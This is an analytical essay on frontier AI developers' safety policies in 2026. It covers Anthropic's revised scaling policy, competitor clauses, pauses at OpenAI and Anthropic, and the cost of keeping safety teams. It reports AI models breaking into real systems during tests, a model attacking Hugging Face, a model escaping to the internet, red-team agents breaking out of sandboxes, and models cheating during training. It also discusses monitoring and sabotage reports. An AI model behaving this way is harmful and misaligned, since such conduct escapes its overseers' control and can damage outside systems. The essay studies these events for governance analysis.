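| Helping expert teams make novel weapons | ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic never clearly defined | ASL-3 protections for more uses, and policy proposals | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against states |
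| Automating AI research | A case that risks were acceptable once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Roadmap goals and Risk Reports, at a much higher threshold | A strong argument covering users, company insiders and the models themselves |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Report on the models' abilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
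| Missing safeguards | Pause, unless the competitor exception applied | Delay only in certain situations involving competitors | – |

Anthropic kept all its existing protections. The changes affect how it will handle more dangerous models later. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons and references to cyberattacks from the policy, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the new text.

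Requiring a "strong argument" is much more flexible than requiring a list of controls. Anthropic says, plausibly, that it can't yet specify in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need. But thezvi asks who decides whether an argument is strong, and for now it is the company that wants to release the model. He also doubts that anyone who trusts Anthropic to judge its own arguments would trust every other developer to judge theirs.

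### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

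Anthropic has made two promises to delay, one that requires it to have a clear lead and one that requires it to show that all its competitors are safe. Suppose that Anthropic and two other companies, one careful and one careless, are each a month away from a highly capable model. Neither promise would apply, because the careless company alone is enough to prevent both conditions from being met. thezvi points out that Anthropic left out the case of a strong competitor with worse safeguards, which he considers the most likely one.

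The standard of evidence also favours going ahead, because Anthropic doesn't have to delay if it is unsure whether it has a lead. Competitors keep their unreleased models secret, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal of the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The starting point can matter even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose two developers would each accept an expensive safeguard if the other did too. If both start with the safeguard, neither has a reason to drop it, but if both start without it, each can wait indefinitely for the other to adopt it. Anthropic's competitors never all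 started from the stronger position, so the old wording didn't guarantee strong safeguards across developers either.

Third, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard that it lacks, if the safeguard would clearly reduce risk and Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost. The company won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Anthropic replaced the pause with some new obligations. If it decides to go ahead with a dangerous model partly because competitors would create the danger anyway, it must publish a comparison with those competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report. Under the old exception, Anthropic would have had to argue its case mainly to the government.

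### Four revisions in under five months

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, and not always in the same direction:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated research and stated that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
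| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the threshold for automated research again and limited who sees the full Risk Reports |

Version 3.1 came after readers complained about unclear wording. Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations its promises don't cover. This indicates its intentions, but Anthropic could consider a pause, decide against it and still have kept its word. Version 3.2 is an improvement because Anthropic now needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

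The new weapons threshold in version 3.3 is harder to classify. Previously, to meet it, a model had to give significant help towards weapons far more damaging than Covid-19. Now the damage only has to be comparable to that of Covid-19, but the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred. A model that gave an expert team a lot of help without replacing the specialist might have met the old threshold but wouldn't meet the new one.

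Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4, a model reaches this threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI as a whole is progressing, or Anthropic expects it to progress, at twice the normal rate, and automation is a plausible cause.

"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. Because progress compounds, this squares the yearly growth factor rather than doubling it. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows ninefold. At twice the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

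The wording excludes one important case. Suppose a chip shortage would have slowed progress from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate relative to progress without it, but the threshold wouldn't apply because progress wouldn't have sped up. Anthropic defends this by saying it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration. That makes sense for this danger, but outsiders may also worry about how much research people no longer do or check themselves, which could grow a lot while the overall pace stays the same.

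Version 3.4 also narrowed the group of employees who must see an unredacted Risk Report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic gave security and the company's growth as reasons. Two hundred is still a lot of people who could object, though the company chooses who they are. To Anthropic's credit, the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the year's changes to the policy, so readers don't have to find them by comparing versions.

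Anthropic has activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written article from November that relays a Financial Times report. If that part is the threshold for automated research, its main obligations are the roadmap goals and reports in the table above, unless Anthropic also has a clear lead or all its competitors have strong safeguards.

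### How a commitment steers research

A safety commitment can change what researchers work on long before it stops a launch. For example, Anthropic's old policy did not allow it to launch certain models without the ASL-3 filters and security controls against chemical and biological weapons.

Such work attracts staff because finishing it sooner can bring a launch forward. Suppose a new model will earn $5 million a day, and 20 more engineers could finish its filters 30 days sooner. Moving them is worth $150 million to the company, regardless of how much harm the filters prevent. The hypothetical lie detector might prevent more harm, but if no launch depends on it, its leader can't offer managers a comparable gain. The incentive to add staff to the filters also disappears once they meet the standard, because improving them further no longer brings any launch forward.

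Holden Karnofsky, who led development of version 3.0, believes that Anthropic wouldn't have made Claude as resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without something like the old policy. Once researchers had developed the classifiers, other departments had to build them into the product, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and make sure companies reselling Claude used them too. Many people in those departments had other priorities, and a public commitment that the leadership supported helped settle arguments about whose work came first.

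Karnofsky was much less sure that this was the best use of their time. Strong protection on a few subjects may be worth less than moderate protection on many. He thought the old policy had drawn the security effort towards preventing model theft, for example by limiting how much data could leave the company's systems. He also thought Anthropic might have neglected less glamorous improvements that would help against many kinds of attack. Although he believed commitments help to get difficult work done, he considered them a bad way to find out which work matters most.

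An older example comes from Anthropic's review of the policy's first year. The policy originally required the company to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. Anthropic concluded that this forced teams to repeat tests when they could have been designing better ones, so it extended the interval to six months. Testing less often may have improved the tests, but it also leaves more time for a dangerous ability to go unnoticed.

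### The case for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

This argument assumes that competitors would be unwilling to join a pause, that Anthropic would fall far behind if it paused, and that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. Anthropic is a poor judge of the last assumption because it has a financial interest in believing it. Any developer that believed itself more careful than average could use the same reasoning to keep going, and if they all did, none of them would pause. The argument could still be right, but this is a good reason for someone outside the company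 to assess it.

Karnofsky added that the old safeguards for the most capable models were not achievable. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the company's models from the best-resourced states in that time without stopping development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. A difficult but achievable target can motivate a team, but this one mostly left people choosing between projects that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary improvements.

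He also thought the threat of a pause distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could do the company enormous damage, so there was strong pressure to find that it hadn't. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

Anthropic's public statements fit this account. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this capability was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, so it did some of what crossing the threshold would have required. Still, critics can fairly point out that Anthropic removed the threshold just as it was becoming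 difficult to deny that a model had crossed it.

Whether honesty about risk is more useful than a promise to pause depends on how often admitting a danger leads the company or someone else to act. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a company develops a truly dangerous model. Under its old policy, it admits the danger 40% of the time and pauses in half of those cases, so it stops 20% of dangerous models. Under its new policy, it admits the danger 90% of the time, because doing so has milder consequences for the company, but pauses in only a tenth of those cases, so it stops 9%. The new policy produces a public warning without a pause in 81% of cases, compared with 20% under the old one. It stops more dangerous models overall only if such warnings lead a government or someone else to intervene more than about 18% of the time.

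Karnofsky himself gives a reason to doubt that warnings would be that effective. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, yet more than nine months later it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects future models to spend a long time in this grey area. He thinks a company that paused alone would seem alarmist and would mostly help its competitors raise money and hire. But if governments would dismiss a pause as alarmist, they may well ignore a Risk Report too.

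### Whether the promise ever constrained Anthropic

Critics answer that a company shows how much a promise meant when the promise becomes hard to keep. thezvi thinks the main point of the safety levels was to force Anthropic to act as agreed or at least admit that it hadn't. He thinks version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also endorses another commenter's reply to the argument about distorted assessments. The commenter argues that if a company can't trust itself to measure its models honestly when a pause is at stake, it has shown that voluntary self-regulation doesn't work.

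The old promise did constrain Anthropic to some extent. The company put a lot of staff time into the ASL-3 protections and accepted that its filters would annoy some customers. The promise seems to have worked while keeping it was burdensome but manageable, and to have failed once keeping it might have meant falling behind for years. This is still bad news for anyone who relied on it, because developers would probably lose the most by pausing the models that most need a pause.

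Removing the pause commitment may also make a pause harder to carry out. thezvi worries that Anthropic no longer has a reason to maintain the practical ability to stop. A company that expects it may have to pause can keep cash in reserve and avoid contracts that assume continuous growth. In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, lists version 3.0 alongside deals for $500 billion of computing power. Anthropic would presumably find it hard to pay for such deals during a long pause.

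Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Calvin with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including strict filtering of biological questions and delaying the release of Claude Mythos. thezvi accepts that these sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make them in several cases. The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes restrains itself without having promised to. But competitors and regulators can't tell from it when Anthropic will do so next, and letting them know that was the main advantage of a published trigger.

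Karnofsky began arguing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and thought that dropping the promise at the last moment would have set a worse example. Changing a rule openly before it applies is more honest than ignoring it later. But Anthropic also had a reason to change the rule before having to follow it, because it expected its most demanding thresholds to matter soon.

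### How Williams and Freund changed their minds

Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, had a rather negative first reaction to version 3.0. They worried that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that commitment would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators, and they doubted that a report admitting to high risk would have the same effect.

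They became more positive after comparing the company's three realistic options. It could have kept the promise and paused, but by its own reasoning it would then have lost its influence. It could have kept the promise and later used the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks, which they thought was the best option.

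Williams and Freund's conclusion depends partly on their low expectations of the promise. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they didn't think much had been lost. Someone who had given a pause a 50% chance would have lost much more and could reasonably reject the trade while agreeing with them about everything else.

They still worried that other companies might use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything in return. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as requiring board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. And if only regulation can solve the problem of competition, they thought Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for it.

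### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its safeguards depend on other developers' before Anthropic did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

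OpenAI's exception is narrower than the one Anthropic had at the time, because OpenAI can lower its safeguards only after a competitor has released a dangerous model. Outsiders should also learn when it does so. The weak point is the judgement about overall risk. Once one dangerous model is freely available, a second may add little danger, so this condition will often be easy to meet. If several developers each settle for being slightly safer than the least careful one, a single reckless release could lower standards across the industry.

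In its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar position a year later. Anthropic probably attracted more criticism because it had been the first to publish a framework and had given the impression that it would pause even if other developers did not.

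The pledges made at the 2024 Seoul summit were worded more strictly. The companies promised to set risk thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. This seems hard to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, which lets it go ahead because its competitors do. Anthropic could argue that each company sets its own thresholds and can therefore take competitors into account, but then the Seoul promise would rule out very little.

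### Counting kept and broken promises

Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. Compliance with this promise is the easiest to count. METR found that at least four of the companies had still not published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. This measures only whether a document exists, so a company could pass with a very weak one.

After the policy's first year, Anthropic reported four lapses of its own, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the specified tests without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and not designed the tests in one area to provide the required safety margin. In response, it lengthened the testing interval, clarified the rule about replacing tests and stopped treating a precise safety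 margin as achievable. In three of the four cases, therefore, it changed the rule it had failed to follow. Each change has a sensible explanation, but a company that always responds to lapses this way will make its policy easier to follow every year.

A broader count would have to deal with promises that were neither clearly kept nor clearly broken:

| What happened to the promise | Example | Likely result in a simple count |
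|---|---|---|
| The developer kept it when it fell due | Anthropic's ASL-3 protections | Kept |
| The developer narrowly missed it | Anthropic's tests, three days late | Broken |
| The developer withdrew it before it fell due | Anthropic's promise to pause | Left out |
| The developer restated it in different words | OpenAI's 20% computing pledge | Depends on the wording used |
| It never came into force | Anthropic's promise to lobby the US government if it lowered its safeguards because of a competitor | Kept or left out |

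Late tests count against Anthropic in this table, but its withdrawn promise to pause, which was far more important, might not count at all. A developer could get a perfect score by withdrawing every promise shortly before it became hard to keep. To prevent this, whoever keeps the count should list each promise on the day the developer makes it, leave it on the list after any rewrite, and record how close the developer was to having to act on it when the wording changed.

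## How work is paused and restarted

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, but by early December both it and OpenAI had paused parts of their work several times. Most of these pauses stopped the training or release of models so that safety work could catch up, but one suspended safety tests for dangerous abilities. News reports use the same word for both kinds, although the first gives safety researchers more time and the second removes a check on models that may still be improving.

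The companies themselves decided on all of these pauses:

| What stopped | Trigger | Duration | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Attack on Hugging Face, and early signs that a new model was dangerous | Two weeks, over by 18 August | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run of this kind | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
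| OpenAI: training and internal use of frontier models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | Confidence in the added safeguards |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results in safety tests | Still held back on 18 November | Meeting the company's safety standards |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | Faulty environments were outpacing reviews | About a month, from April | Re-certification of each repaired environment |
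| Anthropic: most new product features | Growing exposure to attackers | From April to early summer for most teams | Exit criteria for each team |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations (safety work) | Models broke into real systems during tests | Resumed by 31 August | Testers follow new practices |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | The same | Several weeks, and longer for some | A new monitoring classifier or a manual review |
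| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | No incident, but a higher safety standard | At least six weeks, from November to January | Satisfaction with progress on safety and security |

### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for good results) on its latest models for two weeks. The company disclosed the pause after it had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August. OpenAI was responding to its models' attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks in its safety framework.

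OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but smaller runs went ahead and supplied some of the evidence it wanted about the models' behaviour. It probably couldn't have got this evidence any other way, since testing a training method requires training something. As Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out, both companies had slowed down rather than stopped.

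The security measures also seem to have interrupted some safety research. Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped every research cluster run that let a frontier model execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 18 August, many workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. That is the right order, because a pause meant to help safety work catch up could otherwise delay it.

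The largest run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Under one of the new requirements, staff have 30 minutes to check any report from the monitoring system that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't establish that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. This pause depends on staff in OpenAI's account, although Fortune (2026) described it as automatic. The monitoring also creates a lasting new demand for computing power, equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

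OpenAI was vaguer about the evidence of alignment it wanted before restarting. It reported that in one test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. A result like this could help decide whether to restart, but OpenAI didn't state in either post what rate it would have accepted or who had to be satisfied.

The next pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Early reports, such as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked it to agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. OpenAI later said the trigger was a research model that had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Before training resumed, the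 company said it would restart only when it was confident in its additional safeguards and that it expected to need more pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*.

To gain that confidence, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. This was a better test than a checklist because the safeguards could fail it. The standard for passing is less reassuring, because OpenAI claimed only, in the statement quoted by The Tribune, that it had found no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed. Harder ways may remain.

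Outsiders learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found separate weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

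Training also resumed in a more restricted form, with one restriction from the autumn still in place. OpenAI keeps frontier models off the live internet during training until it judges that better safeguards justify more access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company didn't say what those improvements would look like, so there is no public test for lifting the restriction.

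It is harder to tell whether OpenAI cancelled or paused the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI gave up on releasing Astra's successor in September after it did worse in safety tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards. The difference between cancelling and pausing matters less for a finished model than for a research team, because OpenAI presumably still has the model and could release it later.

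OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" be involved in deciding whether a model proceeds, so it hasn't committed to involving either every time.

### When Anthropic suspended a safety test

Outside organisations test how well Anthropic's unreleased models can hack, with some protective filters switched off so the results show what the models can really do. Anthropic halted these tests after models broke into real computer systems during some of them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also briefly halted its internal cyber tests.

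Anthropic didn't say when the halt began. It started reviewing records of its tests on 23 July, according to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, so the halt probably began around then or later. The outside tests had resumed by 31 August.

Stopping was reasonable because the tests had become dangerous. But for up to about six weeks, outside testers couldn't measure how well Anthropic's newest models could hack. If the company had launched one in that time, it would have had less outside evidence than usual about how dangerous the model was. A developer could prevent this by delaying any release that depends on a suspended test until the test resumes. Anthropic didn't mention such a rule in its account.

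Anthropic's conditions for restarting were fairly concrete, and an auditor could check most of them. By default, testers should run the model without internet access and verify the setup before every evaluation. Before a run, they should let the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also check that the task can be solved, because models tend to look for other routes when it can't. They should tell the model which targets are off limits and monitor it continuously. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices.

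### Anthropic's development pauses

After the same incidents, Anthropic stopped reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. By 31 August most of the training had resumed. Some environments still needed a manual review, and others needed an improved version of the monitoring classifier. On 19 August, when Anthropic's pause was probably under way or only just over, Axios reported the company's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

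Anthropic had already paused work on a larger scale in April, when it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes to the environments in use for about a month and rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as tasks in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, and readmitted each one only after repairs. The results still depended on reviewers' judgement, and Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

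Also in April, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to strengthen security. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the engineers' move as part of the response to the summer's incidents, but according to Anthropic, it happened before those incidents.

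Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria make it harder for managers to take their engineers back too soon, but they don't determine who will maintain the new defences afterwards. Anthropic didn't say how many of the engineers stayed. The effort also took priority over research where necessary, so it may have delayed other safety work. It was probably one reason Anthropic postponed its extreme-security prototype in May.

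### How much six weeks can achieve

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving model abilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

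Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time for an international agreement. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development as a whole is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

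They disagree mainly about what remains to be done. Six weeks can be long enough for work with a known end, such as fixing vulnerabilities in internal systems. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 of these, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Six weeks is very short for research that might fail, such as the hypothetical lie detector. If the main dangers come from problems that need such research, a short delay will leave most of them unsolved even if everyone works hard.

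Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The post does accept that Anthropic moved something, because the company had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus. The delay is therefore probably real, but outsiders can't tell how long preparing the run would have taken anyway.

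### Dates and tests

A paused safety project needs a fixed date on which somebody has to restart it, extend the pause or cancel it, even if the condition for restarting hasn't been met. Otherwise, it may be forgotten. A paused training run is less likely to be forgotten because many people are waiting to restart it, and a fixed restart date gives them a reason to go ahead even if the safety work isn't finished.

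Anthropic's pretraining delay is sensibly designed for a development pause because it lasts at least six weeks, and the company has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Its weakness is that Anthropic hasn't published what would satisfy it. The company's new waiting period has a fixed length instead. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic won't use it for research that makes later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research immediately. Outsiders know exactly how long this wait should last, but it ends on schedule even if researchers have just found something alarming.

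Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a restart test for the whole industry. Developers would agree on a shared limit to their models' abilities and stay within it until they could monitor the models better. This would reduce the fear of falling behind during a pause. One of his proposed measures of ability is how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Exame points out that this measure is problematic because developers use different data, and because later training can make a model more capable without changing its score.

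### What makes a stop reversible

Paused work is much easier to restart if the people who were doing it stay together, because they have rarely written down everything they learned. OpenAI's two-week pause didn't require anyone to leave, whereas closing Superalignment split up the team.

Preserved data and tools also make work easier to restart. In February, Anthropic saw signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat during training. It went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier, changed the faulty environments and resumed training. Without that copy, it might have lost far more work. A paused safety team should likewise keep its test data, code and failed versions, and occasionally check that the code still runs on new models.

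A paused project can easily lose its computing power because another team will start using the chips at once. Managers can lend the chips on condition that the other team returns them when the project resumes. Otherwise the restarted team has to compete for chips again, perhaps against a product that now depends on them. A written test for when the project should restart also gives the team grounds to ask for its people and chips back.

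The outcomes in this table run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Outcome | Example | What restoring it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Pause with a date | Anthropic's pretraining delay | Starting the run |
| Pause with a test but no date | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | Passing a review or installing a new classifier |
| Pause until the company is confident | OpenAI's September pause | A judgement by the company |
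| Research deprioritised, with its tools kept | Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | Moving researchers back |
| Goal retired without a successor | Anthropic's alignment goal | A new goal, and possibly more staff |
| Team dissolved | OpenAI's Superalignment team | New staff, chips and time to relearn what the old team knew |
| Promise withdrawn | Anthropic's promise to pause | New wording, and years of keeping to it |

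The last two could reasonably swap places, since a developer can rewrite a promise quickly but regains trust slowly.

OpenAI has cases near both ends of the scale. It restarted its paused training within weeks but hasn't re-formed the Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams. Anthropic's stops are mostly in the upper half, except for the goal it retired and the promise it withdrew. Google DeepMind's best-known case is in the middle, because the team kept its researchers and tools but set no date for reconsidering the decision. Too little is public about stopped safety work at Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers to place them on the scale.

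With one exception, the stops in the table that were easy to reverse affected model development, and the rest affected safety work or promises. The exception is Anthropic's suspended cyber tests, which were safety work but resumed within weeks. Developers need such tests to release their models, so somebody was probably waiting for them. Long-term safety research is less likely to have anyone waiting for it.

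### When to keep a small team

Keeping a stop reversible costs money. A simple rule is to keep a small team if

holding cost < chance that the work is needed × cost of rebuilding and delay

Suppose managers pause work on the lie detector and could keep two of its five researchers for a year at a cost of $2 million. If the company needs the detector that year and has nobody left who understands it, rebuilding the team and waiting for results will cost $15 million. Keeping the two researchers is worthwhile if the chance of needing the detector is above about 13%, where the expected loss from having no team equals the $2 million cost of keeping them. The expected loss is $3 million at a 20% chance and $1.5 million at a 10% chance.

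Few people could confidently say whether the chance is 10% or 20%, so managers may find it easier to judge whether it is clearly above or below 13%. The rule also assumes that two people can restart the project at no extra cost. If restarting would still cost $5 million, keeping them would save only $10 million, so the chance would have to be 20% just to break even.

A more serious omission is that the $15 million covers only the company's costs, not harm to other people. If a deceptive model could also do $100 million of damage to others before the company rebuilt the detector, a 10% chance of needing it would mean an expected loss of $11.5 million. The company might still let the team go if it expected others to bear most of that loss.

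Applying the rule one year at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the company expects much more capable models by the third year, so it puts the chance of needing the detector at 5% this year, 5% next year and 40% in the third. The expected loss in the first year is only $0.75 million, so under the rule the company would let the researchers go. But there is about a 46% chance of needing them at some point in the three years, which makes the expected loss without them about $6.9 million, while keeping them for all three years costs at most $6 million. Keeping them is therefore better, unless the company is sure it can rebuild the team before the third year.

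The two researchers also have to want to stay. If they have nothing to do except wait, they will probably find other jobs, and the company will have paid the holding cost for nothing. The company could ask them to run the existing detector on each new model, which would keep the code working and might reveal that the detector is needed sooner than expected. If they are also needed on another safety project, the holding cost should include whatever that project loses without them.

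## Who gains from safety work and who can object when it stops

A developer deciding whether to keep two lie-detector researchers has little financial reason to consider the damage a deceptive model could do to other people. This weak incentive affects some kinds of safety work much more than others. It also matters who, inside or outside the company, could object if the developer let the researchers go.

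### Safety work that pays for itself

A business that uses an AI agent to process invoices wants the agent to follow instructions, so research that makes current models more reliable helps developers sell them. Misuse filters pay for themselves when a company can't release a model without them. Security also pays for itself, because business customers demand it before handing over confidential data and because a stolen model could compete with the original.

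Basic alignment research on future models rarely has a customer. If the lie-detector team publishes a method that works, competitors can use it without paying for the failed versions. The developer would also have borne only part of the harm that the method prevents. Suppose $2 million of research would reduce the chance of a $10 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. That prevents $10 million of expected damage, so the research is well worth doing. But if the company would bear only 5% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its expected saving is $0.5 million, which is less than the research costs.

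Interpretability can fall on either side of this line. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the interpretability company Goodfire will analyse OpenAI's models during training to help with debugging and alignment, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work can save a costly training run. It is much harder to justify a budget for interpretability that might reveal a kind of deception nobody has seen yet, although it may matter more.

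### Competition, growth and share sales

Competition makes safety work that delays a launch more expensive, because customers may sign with another company in the meantime. Growth can also make safety research more expensive. Suppose the chips that a safety team uses could earn $10 million a year serving customers. If demand rises and the same chips could earn $25 million next year, managers have to give up an extra $15 million in revenue to continue the same research. They may cut it even if they value it as much as before. A growing company can also afford more research, but its managers decide whether to pay for it.

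Selling shares to the public has mixed effects on safety work. A listed company risks being sued if it misleads investors about that work, which encourages accurate disclosure. But investors will notice a late product in the next set of results, and are unlikely to notice that an alignment project lost its staff. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose. This legal form protects directors who choose to spend money on safety but does much less to force them to, since only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike that balance.

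In its February Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its continued development passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. This could be true, but the test is hard to fail, because if staying near the front counts as a benefit to society, so does much of what Anthropic would want to do for commercial reasons.

Safety work can also bring developers a good reputation, customers and recruits. Amodei called for slower development after researchers had left Anthropic and voiced fears about the technology, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Skilled researchers can easily find other jobs, so developers have reason to listen to them. The attack on Hugging Face has also lost OpenAI a lot of goodwill and led the state of California to sue the company.

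Customers are a less dependable ally. The US government has used Anthropic's technology in military operations, but the Pentagon also banned the company for a time over disagreements about AI safety, according to AFP's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Developers also improve their reputations mostly through safety work that people can see. A developer that cares about its image has a good reason to prevent an attack by its own agents, which would make headlines, but only a weak reason to make sure a research team gets its chips, because the failure to do so usually goes unreported.

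### Who decides at five developers

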